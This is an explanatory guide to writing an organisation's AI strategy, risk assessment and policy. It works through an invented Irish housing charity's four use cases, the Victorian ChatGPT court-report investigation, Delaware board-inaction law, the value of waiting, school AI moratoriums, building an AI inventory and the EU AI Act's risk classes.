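# Writing an organisation's AI strategy, risk assessment and policy

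## What an organisation decides when it adopts an AI policy

An AI policy is an organisation's approved set of rules on who may use which AI systems at work, for what purposes, with which data and under what checks. The need for one became pressing after ChatGPT's public launch in late 2022, when any employee with a web browser could use a capable text-writing system without asking the IT department. When an organisation adopts a policy, it decides whether staff may use chatbots, which information may leave its own systems, and which decisions about people software may influence. It also decides who checks the output and who is responsible for the damage when the output is wrong.

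### Generative AI and AI agents

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content in answer to instructions. The UK Government's *AI Insights*, a guide for public servants, explains how a language model produces text. The model splits the user's words into small pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers that represents some of its meaning and its place in the sentence. It then relates those numbers to one another through layers of calculation and works out a likely continuation. Because the model selects what is likely, it can answer the same question differently on different days, and a fluent answer can be false.

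An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through other software, such as sending messages or making payments, with some independence. An employee can delete a paragraph that an AI system has drafted badly, but an agent with access to the bank account may have made a mistaken payment before anyone checks it.

Some AI used at work is neither of these. Software that scores job applicants, for example, may use older statistical methods that learn patterns from past data and return a ranking. An organisation that writes its policy with only chatbots in mind will leave such software out.

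### Four ways of getting access

Staff reach AI by four routes, which differ in who holds the contract with the supplier and in what happens to the data.

An employee who opens a personal account accepts the supplier's terms for individuals. On ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, the supplier may by default use conversations to train its models, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* The user can switch this off, but only for new conversations. Paying for Plus or Pro does not give the employee business terms. According to the UK Government, suppliers often restrict free services to evaluation and may store the data outside the UK. The employer is not a party to the contract and normally cannot see the conversations or recover them when the employee leaves.

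With a business licence, the organisation signs the contract and manages the accounts. In its privacy commitments of January 2026, OpenAI promises not to train on business customers' data by default and to let the customer decide who has access. OpenAI also lists control over how long it keeps the data for ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, but not for ChatGPT Business, a difference that a buyer who checks only the training promise will miss.

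AI features also arrive in software the organisation already has, as Microsoft 365 Copilot does in Microsoft's office programs. A supplier may add one in a routine update, with no new purchase to prompt a review. The UK Government's main warning about these features is that they may be able to open any data their user can. If a folder of salary records has been open to all staff for years without anyone noticing, a simple question to the assistant could now bring up its contents.

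Finally, an organisation can run a model itself, on its own machines or on servers it rents and controls. It then need not send its data to an AI supplier, but it must handle testing, security and updates itself. Local set-ups usually use smaller models for trying out ideas, and the UK Government cautions that these have the same vulnerabilities as larger ones. Developers who move from a small model to a large one must repeat their tests and add new ones. A middle option is a model hosted by a cloud provider, which gives the organisation more control over its data than a public tool does and leaves it no hardware to maintain.

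### The housing charity and its four use cases

The risk depends on both the route and the purpose. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* gives the example of a tool that drafts marketing emails and also assesses job applications. The second use is riskier because a mistake can deprive someone of a livelihood. Organisations therefore do better to assess use cases than tools. A use case is one AI tool put to one purpose by an identified group of people.

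The worked examples below all use one invented organisation, an Irish housing charity with 400 staff. It starts with no AI policy and is considering four use cases. Every figure in the table is an assumption.

| Use case | Who operates it | Who bears the first cost of an error | Assumed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** A drafting assistant for letters, reports and emails | All staff | The employee, then whoever receives the text | 400 staff |
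| **B.** A public chatbot that answers tenants' questions | The housing team | Tenants | 5,000 homes |
| **C.** Software that ranks job applicants | The personnel team | Applicants | 1,500 applications a year |
| **D.** An agent that processes supplier invoices and can send payments | The finance team | The charity and its suppliers | 12,000 invoices a year |

The four came to the charity in different ways. Some staff already use personal AI accounts to draft letters. This is shadow AI, which means AI used for work without the organisation's approval or knowledge. The ranking function in C came with recruitment software the charity already pays for. B and D are proposals from the teams that would run them.

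A looks the least risky and D the most, though details can change that order. The Australian Government treats a chatbot as low-risk when it answers simple questions during business hours and staff can monitor it. The risk grows when the chatbot runs day and night without supervision and takes harder questions. B could be either kind of chatbot, depending on how the charity sets it up.

### Strategy, risk assessment and policy

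Organisations that work through these choices in an orderly way usually record them in three documents.

The AI strategy sets out what the organisation wants from AI, which uses it will pursue and what it will spend. ICAEW's *AI governance* (2026), a set of questions from the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, links the strategy to the organisation's wider goals and to its need for staff and money. The charity's strategy might start from a complaint that tenants wait too long for answers to routine questions. B is a possible remedy, so it goes on the list of uses to examine.

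In the risk assessment, assessors work out what could go wrong with each use on that list, how likely it is and how severe the harm would be. ICAEW wants them to consider fairness, people's autonomy, possible harm, breaches of law and risks from outside suppliers, as well as the more familiar security risks. For B, they might worry that the chatbot will give a tenant facing eviction the wrong deadline. They would then propose controls, which are measures that make a harm less likely or less severe. One control would limit the chatbot to repairs and rent dates, and another would pass every question about eviction to a member of staff.

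Some risk remains after any control. Whether it is tolerable depends on the organisation's risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk that its governing body (the board, council or trustees with final responsibility) has said it will accept. ICAEW has the board set the overall appetite and approve the detailed tolerances that managers set.

In the policy, the organisation turns the results into rules that bind its staff. The assessment of B might lead to a rule that a public chatbot may answer only from text a named manager has approved, and must always offer the tenant a person to speak to. The organisation may also need to revisit earlier steps. If the assessors can find no affordable control for C, the charity removes C from the strategy, and if tenants start to complain about B, it reopens the assessment.

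Published guidance does not always put the documents in this order. ICAEW asks about the policy before it asks about risk management, and the Australian Government tells beginners to write a policy as part of its first practice and to set up risk screening only in its third. These orders conflict less than they appear to, because some rules can be written without a risk assessment. On the first day, the charity can forbid staff to paste tenants' records into personal accounts, but it cannot sensibly write the rule on eviction questions until somebody has studied the chatbot.

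Below the policy sit more detailed documents. Usage varies, but a standard is generally a specific requirement that someone can test, a procedure is a set of step-by-step instructions, and guidance is advice from which staff may depart with good reason. For D, the charity might divide the matter like this:

- **Policy:** no AI agent may pay a supplier without a named person's approval.
- **Standard:** payments above €1,000 need two approvers, and the agent's login cannot change a supplier's bank details. (The threshold is an assumption.)
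- **Procedure:** the finance officer opens the day's queue, compares each invoice with its purchase order, and approves or rejects it.
- **Guidance:** examples of false invoices and what gave them away.

Separating the four layers saves the board time. Trustees approve the principle once, and the head of finance can change the threshold or rewrite the steps when the software changes. If the charity put all four in the policy, it would need another board paper each time the invoice system's screens changed.

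An organisation can put its rules for everyday use of generative AI in its AI policy or in a separate acceptable use policy. *Develop an AI Policy*, from the New Zealand association AI Forum NZ, accepts either as long as the distinction between the two stays clear. For a charity of 400 people, one document is probably easier to find and follow. AI Forum NZ also says that a policy achieves little without supporting work such as risk assessment, human oversight, training and a list of the systems in use.

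### How many people and firms use AI

In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% used it at least a few times a week, and 16% used it daily, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's running record of workplace use. In November, Kemp (2026) reported for Gallup in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, though most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

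Counts of firms are lower. In December, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that a quarter of US business establishments use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

Most of the gap comes from the difference between counting firms and counting people. According to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of the workforce. If nine firms have five employees each, another has 400, and only the largest uses AI, then 10% of firms have adopted AI but 90% of workers are employed by an adopter. The effect is smaller in real data. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32%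 when firms are weighted by number of employees.

Survey results also depend on the period covered. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in the past two weeks (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, U.S. Census Bureau, 2026), whereas Gallup's 53% includes people who use it a few times a year. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of US workers use AI at least monthly, which falls between Gallup's yearly and weekly figures, as expected.

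The survey's wording has also changed. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. Allen found that reported adoption in manufacturing more than doubled across the change. Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an executive order led the Bureau to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence or SI" on the form from 19 October 2026, with a note giving the old name. The figure reported in December probably rests on the new wording, so small changes since the autumn may reflect the wording rather than adoption.

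Survey estimates of AI adoption also depend on who answers. In late 2025, about one business in ten told the Census Bureau that it did not know whether it used AI. Shadow AI could widen the gap between what employers report and what employees do, but Allen doubts that it still explains much of the gap, because executives themselves now report high adoption.

Payment records do not depend on memory. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to corporate spending data from the payments company Ramp, cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). But these records leave out free tools and AI features inside other software, so they miss much of the AI that reaches an organisation by two of the four routes.

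The averages for all firms are a poor guide for an employer of the charity's size. Willison calculated an AI use rate of 40.7% among US firms with 250 or more employees, using six successive Census surveys up to October 2026. The Irish evidence is older. *Understanding of AI and its use in Ireland*, from the Central Statistics Office (CSO), describes a survey of enterprises with at least ten people in manufacturing, construction and selected services, which may not include a housing charity. The CSO figures show that 57.7% of large enterprises used AI in 2025, against 20.2% of all enterprises.

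In Gallup's August survey, 49% of employees said that their organisation had integrated AI into its practices, but only 26% said that it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. An organisation can have an AI policy without communicating a plan, so some of the other employees may work under rules they have never read. Outside technology, finance and professional services, Gallup found that between 8% and 17% of employees used AI daily, depending on the industry. If the charity's staff used AI at the same rates as those American employees, between 32 and 68 of its 400 people would be using it every day before the trustees had approved any rules.

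## Deciding now, waiting on purpose, or putting it off

When an employer has no AI policy, its staff decide for themselves whether and how to use AI. At the housing charity, a caseworker who wants help with a letter decides which tool to use, how much of the tenant's file to paste into it and how closely to read the result. A colleague may believe that the charity forbids all of this. The charity is responsible for what they both do, but nobody with the authority to accept the risk has considered it.

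The trustees can end that situation by approving rules now. They can also decide to wait, for stated reasons and until a stated date, or leave AI off the agenda. The last two look alike from outside because the charity doesn't buy or launch anything in either case, but when the trustees wait on purpose, staff know what they may do in the meantime.

### What workers know about their employer's rules

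In a poll with the broadcaster CNBC, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 55% of US workers reported no official AI policy at their employer. Another 34% said AI use was optional, 6% said it was required and 5% said it was prohibited. In the same poll, 29% of workers said they used AI every day. The trade news site CIO Dive reports a sample of 1,686 workers and students and dates the poll to July.

The 55% measures what workers know. Someone who has never opened the staff handbook gives the same answer as someone whose employer has no written policy, so the answers don't fully support SurveyMonkey's summary that most companies have no official policy. The answer options also mix whether a policy exists with what it contains. An employer with detailed rules that allow some uses and forbid others fits only under "optional", along with employers that let staff use AI without any rules. The accounting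 firm EY's figure, that 98% of large US companies have a policy, is compatible with the 55% only if many workers are unaware of their employer's policy or work for smaller firms.

Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026), from a commercial site, reports a survey of 2,078 US workers in which 44% said that their employer had no clear policy or that they were unsure whether one existed. That is lower than SurveyMonkey's figure, even though it includes the unsure. For a caseworker handling a tenant's file, a policy she has never heard of has the same effect as no policy. Daily use varies more between surveys, at 38% in Founder Reports' and 16% in Gallup's. None of these percentages deserves much weight on its own.

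### A court report drafted with ChatGPT

A case from Victoria, Australia, shows the risk of having general rules on technology and privacy but none on AI. Around September 2023, a child protection worker in the state's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing used ChatGPT to draft a Children's Court report on a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's information commissioner, OVIC, found that the court report recorded the father's use of the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed the parents' strengths. The text understated the danger to the child, though neither the department nor the court changed any decision because of it.

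The worker's manager had reviewed and signed off the report. About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, a departmental lawyer noticed the odd language. The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and sound more professional, but denied entering personal information. OVIC concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had entered names and other details. It could not verify this, because an employer's browsing logs record visits to ChatGPT but not what users type.

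Colleagues had known for at least three or four months that the worker was using ChatGPT, and the worker had shown them how to use it. The department then reviewed 796 cases that the same unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them. That count is uncertain because the reviewers relied on signs such as American spelling and overblown praise, sometimes disagreed, and often could not tell AI text from poor casework. The department had a more reliable count of visits to the ChatGPT website, which nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees opened between July and December 2023. When the department emailed those employees in April 2024 to ask what they used ChatGPT for, ten replied.

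The department told OVIC that its controls at the time included a policy on acceptable use of technology, online training in privacy and security, the public service code of conduct, and three briefings for managers in May 2023 on the risks of generative AI. It also argued that the worker had broken several provisions of the technology policy. But OVIC held that staff could not be expected to work out from general material whether or how they could use a new kind of tool, and that briefing managers was not an effective way to educate everyone else. It found serious breaches of two state privacy principles, which require reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure.

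Writing its AI rules sooner would not have been enough for the department. On 25 October 2023, weeks after the incident, it issued AI guidance telling all staff not to enter client information into public tools and warning them against using AI for child protection queries. OVIC considered the content broadly fit for purpose but still judged the department's controls inadequate for this work. The guidance also included an instruction for staff to carry out their own risk assessment, which weakened the prohibitions, and it gave no examples of acceptable use. The department had not trained staff in the skills they needed to apply the guidance and had no way to see whether anyone followed it.

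In September 2024 OVIC therefore ordered the department to ban its child protection staff from using such tools and to block 15 named services until 5 November 2026. The department accepted the breaches but maintained that the incident was isolated.

The investigation shows that a regulator may refuse to accept a general confidentiality rule as a reasonable precaution, and that for the most sensitive work it may want a technical block as well as guidance. The investigation cannot establish that specific rules in August 2023 would have stopped this worker.

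### Deciding not to act, and failing to decide

The business judgment rule in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, distinguishes a board that decides to do nothing from one that never decides. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that courts will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and they acted with due care and in good faith. H2O's open casebook page *Aronson v. Lewis* says that shareholders who object must bring facts to undermine the presumption in the board's favour.

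In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court considered the procedural question of when a shareholder may sue on a company's behalf without first asking the board to act. In answering it, the court described the limits of the business judgment rule, in a passage that H2O's *Stone v. Ritter* quotes. The rule does not apply where directors have abdicated their functions or, "absent a conscious decision, failed to act". But "a conscious decision to refrain from acting" can be a valid exercise of business judgment and receive the rule's protection.

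Suppose a Delaware board learns that staff are using chatbots, reads a paper on the risks and resolves to approve no AI tool before June. The business judgment rule can protect that decision. A board that has never discussed AI has made no decision for the rule to protect. Minutes that record only "AI: deferred" fall somewhere in between, because they show a choice but not the reasons for it. According to the State of Delaware, courts judge whether directors took due care by looking at what information they reviewed, how much time they had, how critically they read it and whether they sought expert advice. The usual standard is gross negligence, so directors do not need to have studied everything.

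The contrast matters less in court than it first appears. The Aronson court acknowledged in a footnote that judges had also used business judgment concepts in cases of inaction. *Wrongful Omissions by Corporate Directors* (Miller, 2008) separates deliberate omissions, where directors consider a step and reject it, from mere omissions, where the step never occurs to them. The business judgment rule cannot cover mere omissions, because it examines how directors reached a decision and in these cases they made none. Yet shareholders very rarely win such cases. Under *Stone v. Ritter*, a 2006 Delaware ruling, they must prove either that the directors knowingly failed to set up any reporting system or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it.

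Miller points out the odd result that a shareholder can attack a careless decision as grossly negligent, but to attack a careless omission must also show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. A board that never thought about AI might therefore be harder to sue than one that thought about it badly. This weakens any attempt to use Aronson to frighten directors into action.

Shareholders of the Walt Disney Company brought such a claim over the hiring and dismissal of Michael Ovitz, who left after fourteen months with a severance payment in the tens of millions of dollars. In an early ruling, published by the Delaware Courts, the judge thought the claim serious enough to consider because the complaint suggested that the directors had exercised no business judgment at all. Mondaq's *The Disney Decision* reports that the directors won only after a trial, when the court found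 that every director had met the duty to act in good faith.

The business judgment rule protects directors against claims over the company's losses, but it gives the company no defence against a tenant, a job applicant or a regulator. In Victoria, OVIC asked whether the department had taken reasonable steps, and a minute recording a decision to wait would not have shown that it had. Delaware's approach also does not apply everywhere. Miller contrasts it with a New Jersey case where the court held a director liable for failing to detect and stop officers who were taking money held in trust. The trustees of an Irish charity and the members of a public body answer to their own laws and regulators, and they need advice on those.

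Trustees who record what they knew and why they chose to wait can later explain the decision to a regulator, a funder or a tenant, under whatever law applies. They must still monitor the matter after the vote.

### When waiting has value

There are good reasons to wait. A charity that signs a three-year contract today may find next year that a better product costs half as much, or that its office software has gained the same function. Laws also change. The EU has postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and some employers that had held off preparing for the original date saved themselves work. Some commitments are also hard to undo, such as reorganising a team or offering a service that tenants come to rely on.

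Economists have worked out when such reasons should prevail. In the standard book on the subject, *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck stress the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Pindyck (1990) illustrates the main idea with a small example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*.

A firm can build a factory for $800 and can never get the money back. The factory makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

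- **Build now.** The expected price is $100 in every year. At 10%, an income of $100 a year for ever, starting today, is worth $1,100 now. After the $800 cost, the firm gains $300.
- **Wait a year, then build only if the price has risen.** There is a one-in-two chance that the firm spends $800 next year, which is $727 in today's money, and receives an income worth $1,500 today. Half of the $773 difference is about $386.

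Building now passes the usual investment test because it earns more than it costs. Waiting is still better by $86, because the firm avoids spending $800 on a factory that could turn out to be worth only $550. By waiting, the firm gives up the first year's income. If the factory cost less than $642, that lost income would outweigh the benefit of waiting and the firm should build at once. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) uses a more general model and finds that it can be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its costs. This result concerns irreversible projects whose benefits and costs fluctuate continuously, so it does not apply to a software licence that can be cancelled next month.

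Pindyck says this argument holds only if the spending is irreversible and the firm can invest later. He adds that the case for waiting weakens as delay becomes more costly. In his example, the firm also learns the price after a year at no charge. Few organisations get such information free. A charity will not learn whether a chatbot gives tenants correct answers just by waiting. Somebody has to run a trial or obtain the results of someone else's.

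The example also leaves out harm that continues during a delay. Pindyck's firm loses only income while it waits, whereas the charity's staff go on pasting text into personal accounts. If waiting caused the firm extra losses worth more than $86 in today's money, it should build at once. But such losses count against waiting only if acting now would prevent them. Two of the charity's decisions show the difference, using assumed figures.

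The first is the tenants' chatbot. The contract costs €60,000 with no refund. Over its life the chatbot will save €120,000 if tenants take to it and €20,000 if they prefer to phone, and the two are equally likely. If the charity signs today, it can expect savings of €70,000 and a net gain of €10,000. If it instead waits six months for the results of another housing association's trial, and these settle the question, it will sign only in the good case, for an average gain of €30,000. Even if the delay costs €5,000 in staff time, waiting gains €15,000 more than signing today. Shadow AI does not change this calculation, because a chatbot for tenants would not stop a caseworker from using her personal account.

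The other decision is whether to adopt a rule against putting tenants' details into personal accounts. Writing and announcing the rule costs €1,000, and the trustees can amend it at any meeting. Without it, there is a 10% chance over six months of a disclosure that costs the charity €50,000, an expected loss of €5,000. If the rule halves that chance, it reduces the expected loss by €2,500. Waiting would postpone the €1,000 expense but leave the charity exposed to the larger expected loss. The rule pays for itself if it prevents at least a fifth of that loss, though the Victorian case is a reason not to assume that a written rule will do so on its own.

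Irreversibility thus favours waiting on the contract and acting on the rule, since the charity cannot recall a tenant's file once an employee has sent it to a supplier. The same reasoning sorts the rest of the charity's choices:

| Decision | How easily the charity can reverse it | What continues while it waits |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on tenants' details | Easily, at the next trustees' meeting | Staff paste details into personal accounts |
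| Business licences for the drafting assistant (A) | Easily, if it pays monthly | Some staff use personal accounts for lack of an approved tool |
| Contract for the tenants' chatbot (B) | With difficulty, if the contract runs for years | Tenants wait for answers by phone |
| Switching off the applicant ranking (C) | Easily, in the software's settings | The software goes on ranking applicants |
| Agent that can send payments (D) | With difficulty, once money has left the account | Finance staff handle invoices themselves |

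The theory supports putting off B and D, but gives little reason to delay the rule or switching off C. The drafting assistant is the least clear case, because delaying it does prolong shadow AI. The charity has some reason to wait if the supplier demands a long commitment, but hardly any if it offers monthly terms.

### Two school systems that restricted AI

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, both restricted students' use of generative AI in September 2026. Los Angeles had already banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York had followed shortly afterwards, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026). By May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to embrace the tool, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. An organisation can lift and reimpose a restriction fairly easily, which is one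 advantage a restriction has over a long contract.

New York City's approach comes close to a model of deliberate delay. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) announced a moratorium on generative AI for the 2026–27 school year, from the youngest classes to eighth grade, when most students are 13 or 14. It affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the total. High schools may apply to join five pilots, which each use one approved tool and together cover at most 50,000 students. Weekly use is light, at 15 minutes for one writing tool and no more than one class period for any tool. A coalition of students, parents, teachers and others will assess the moratorium and the pilots.

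New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* sets out the interim rules. Students with disabilities keep the assistive technology in their individual plans. Teachers may continue to use AI to plan lessons if the tool has passed a privacy and security review, but they may not use it for grading, monitoring behaviour or making decisions about students. The coalition's recommendations are due in April 2027.

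The plan is weaker on evidence. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (2026), the mayor says he has yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. This suggests that independent research might change his mind, but the statement sets no standard a study would have to meet. The pilots are all in high schools, so they will provide little evidence about the younger children the moratorium covers.

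In Los Angeles, senior administrators imposed the restriction on their own authority. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reported that members of the elected school board learned of it at a committee meeting. One member, Kelly Gonez, had believed that the previous year's policy was still in force. That policy let students aged 13 or over use approved tools after lessons in responsible use. Neither she nor her colleague Nick Melvoin objected to the restriction itself, but Melvoin was uncomfortable that such a significant step had not come from the board. Officials told the meeting that the restriction would last until further notice, while a spokesperson told the news site K-12 Dive that it would last for the 2026–27 school year to allow a review of classroom use and safeguards.

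The restriction covers an estimated 378,000 students, according to Dale, in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. Filtering software blocks AI sites on the district's laptops and tablets, and on students' own devices when they sign in with a district account. The district cannot otherwise prevent students from using AI at home for schoolwork. The board's AI committee has meetings scheduled until April 2027, so Los Angeles now has a process for deciding on a longer-term approach. In September, the board did not know what its own district had decided.

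Both districts also face the practical difficulty that generative AI is now part of presentation software, translation tools and some predictive text, and that Google's search engine summarises results with it by default (Klein, 2026, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*). Los Angeles told students not to interact with the summaries, though they can hardly avoid seeing them. Victor Lee, a Stanford professor Klein interviewed, expects odd cases in which nobody is sure whether the ban applies. OVIC met the same difficulty in Victoria and left AI features in common search engines off its list of services to block. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, calls it lazy to argue that because AI is in everything, schools should not try to ban it.

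A partial ban can remove the uses that worry people most. It works better if it names those uses, such as having a chatbot write an essay, than if it forbids "AI" in general. If an employer forbids all AI but its search engine and office software supply it by default, staff will break the rule almost immediately.

### Writing down a decision to wait

To turn a delay into a decision, the governing body needs to agree on interim rules, an owner, a review date and the evidence that would change its answer. The charity's trustees could fit these on one page. The dates and numbers here are again assumptions.

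| Part of the decision | What the trustees record in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| What waits | The contracts for the chatbot (B) and the payment agent (D) |
| Interim rules | Nobody enters details of tenants, applicants or suppliers into a personal AI account. Staff may use AI for text that contains no personal or confidential information. The personnel team switches off applicant ranking (C). Thirty staff try the drafting assistant (A) on monthly business licences. |
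| Owner | The head of operations, who answers staff questions within two working days |
| Review date | 14 April 2027, or sooner if someone reports a disclosure, a supplier adds AI to software the charity uses, or the law changes |
| Evidence | For B: another association's chatbot answers 190 of 200 real tenants' questions correctly and passes every eviction question to a person. For D: the supplier shows that the agent cannot pay anyone without a named person's approval. |

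Staff should be able to apply the interim rules without doing their own risk assessment, but the Victorian guidance did not make this possible. Examples help more than additional principles do. For instance, a caseworker may ask a chatbot to tidy a notice about lift repairs, but not a letter about a named tenant's arrears. Removing the tenant's name does not make the letter safe, because OVIC points out that the remaining details may still identify the person.

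The owner handles the odd cases that Lee expects. When the design software gains a button that generates images, staff need one person who can decide whether they may use it, and the trustees need that person to report what came up. The owner also has to collect the evidence. If nobody asks the other housing association for its results, the trustees will have no more evidence in April than they had in December.

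They should set the standard of evidence before the results come in, or supporters and opponents of the chatbot will each find support for their own view. OVIC's approach is a partial model. It let the department apply to end any of the blocks early if it could show that new controls dealt with the privacy risks, and warned that child protection work would require the highest standard of verifiable evidence. It also required four progress reports over the two years. These demands suit a case where a child's safety is at stake, but one report in April is enough for a chatbot that answers questions about bin collections.

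The trustees should also decide what happens if April passes without a review. If the interim ban lapses unnoticed, staff will again have to guess what is allowed, and if it runs on for years, it will keep out useful tools for reasons nobody has checked. The charity could agree in advance that the interim rules stay in force, that the chair must put the review on the next agenda, and that the trustees must give written reasons for any second postponement.

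## Listing the AI in use and the legal duties attached to it

When the charity's trustees set their interim rules, they knew of four use cases, and nobody had looked for others. An AI inventory lists an organisation's AI tools and use cases, with an owner for each. With an inventory, the trustees can see what else their rules must cover, and a lawyer can work out which legal duties apply to each tool.

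### Finding the AI already in use

No single method finds every use of AI. The department in Victoria counted ChatGPT users from its web logs but could not tell what they used it for, and hardly any of them replied when it asked. The count, about 13% of staff, dates from late 2023 and covers one website, so an employer that repeats the exercise today should expect to find more use.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
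|---|---|---|
| Staff survey with an amnesty | Personal accounts, the tasks people use them for, use on phones and at home | People who don't answer, and functions they don't recognise as AI |
| Network and sign-in logs | Visits to AI websites, and outside tools that staff have connected to their work accounts | Phones on mobile data, home computers, AI inside ordinary software, and what anyone typed |
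| Expense claims and card statements | Subscriptions that staff bought and claimed back | Free accounts, and subscriptions people pay for themselves |
| Procurement records | Tools under contract, with prices and renewal dates | Functions the supplier added later, and purchases too small to need approval |
| Questions to suppliers | AI functions in software the charity already has | Tools without a contract, and functions the supplier describes vaguely |

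The charity can start with contracts and expenses, because the finance team already holds them. A finance officer lists every software supplier, then searches a year of claims for the names of AI products and for small monthly charges. This search would miss the applicant ranking (C), which came inside recruitment software that nobody bought as AI. The head of operations therefore sends every software supplier the same questions:

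- Which functions of the product use AI, and which are on by default?
- What data can each function open, where does the data go, and does anyone train models on it?
- Can we switch the function off, for everyone or for some staff?
- Do you class any function as high-risk under the EU AI Act, and when did this type and model first go on sale in the EU?
- Will you tell us before you add or redesign an AI function?

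The staff survey covers which tools people use, for which tasks and with what kind of information. It should give examples, since many people don't think of a translation site or a meeting transcriber as AI. Answers need to identify only the team, not the person. For the amnesty, the trustees promise that nobody will be disciplined for past use reported before a closing date. They should exclude deliberate misuse, such as looking up a neighbour's file.

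An amnesty protects the employee but doesn't remove the charity's legal duties. If a caseworker reports that she pasted a tenant's medical letter into a personal account, the charity may have a personal data breach. If so, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires the charity to notify the regulator, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put the tenant at risk. Somebody who knows data protection law should read the survey answers as they arrive, and the survey should name a person staff can call about a particular case.

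The IT team then checks network logs to count visits to known AI websites. It also checks sign-in logs for outside tools that employees have connected to their work accounts, such as a note-taking app with permission to read someone's calendar and email. Such a tool may be free, and its user may have forgotten about it.

The charity can compare two of these lists to estimate how many tools it has missed. Suppose staff name 12 tools in the survey, the logs contain 15, and 9 are on both lists. The charity knows of 18 tools. The survey found 9 of the 15 tools in the logs, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the tools in use, the 12 tools it found imply a total of 20, so about two are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because a popular tool tends to appear on both lists and an obscure one on neither.

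### Privacy limits on the search

Employees have some right to privacy at work, and a log that identifies them is personal data. Under the GDPR, the charity needs a lawful basis to examine it, must tell staff beforehand and may use no more of it than the purpose requires. Consent is a weak basis, because an employee cannot easily refuse an employer. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had monitored his messages. The Romanian courts had not established whether he knew in advance how far the monitoring would go.

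An Irish case limits what an employer may do with its findings. After someone carved threatening graffiti into a table, a Dublin hospice checked its camera footage, saw an employee taking unauthorised breaks and disciplined him for them. In *Doolin v Data Protection Commissioner* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that the hospice could not use security footage for that separate purpose. Security logs would probably be equally doubtful evidence against an employee who used a chatbot, so the charity gives up little by offering an amnesty.

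Visit counts are enough for an inventory. The IT team can report the number of visits to each website by department, merge any team of fewer than ten people into a larger group, and delete the working file afterwards. Software that records what employees type would provide the records that the Victorian investigators lacked, but it would also copy tenants' files and private messages into another system. The charity would struggle to show that it needs such software to compile a list of tools.

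### Recording each use case

Each use case gets its own entry, even if several share a tool. The entry has seven fields, and the first six describe the facts. "Ability to act" means what the system can do before a person intervenes.

| Field | A. Drafting assistant | B. Tenants' chatbot | C. Applicant ranking | D. Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Draft letters, reports and emails | Answer questions about repairs and rent dates | Order applicants for interview | Match invoices to orders and pay them |
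| Owner | Head of operations | Head of housing | Head of personnel | Head of finance |
| Supplier | One business supplier in the trial, several behind personal accounts | Not yet chosen | The recruitment software's supplier | Not yet chosen |
| Data | Text without personal details, under the interim rules | Tenants' questions, which may include names and health details | CVs and application forms | Invoices, purchase orders, bank details |
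| People affected | Staff and whoever receives the text | Tenants of 5,000 homes | 1,500 applications a year | Suppliers, including sole traders |
| Ability to act | None, since a person sends the text | Answers tenants before anyone checks | Changes whose application staff read first | Can send payments |

The owner opens a new entry when the purpose, the data or the people affected change. If housing officers start using the drafting assistant to summarise complaints, that is a new use affecting a new set of people. The inventory should also keep entries for tools that are switched off or only proposed. The personnel team has switched C off, but a new manager could switch it on again without knowing why it was off.

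The seventh field, the legal class, requires a screening against the law.

### The AI Act's classes

The EU AI Act gives most of its duties to providers, who develop AI systems, and fewer to deployers, who use them under their own authority. The charity is normally a deployer. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk for AI systems.

The top tier consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. An add-on that rates employees' moods in video meetings is therefore illegal, however the charity acquired it. High-risk systems are the next tier and carry long lists of duties. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, carry duties of openness towards the people who interact with them. Everything else is minimal risk.

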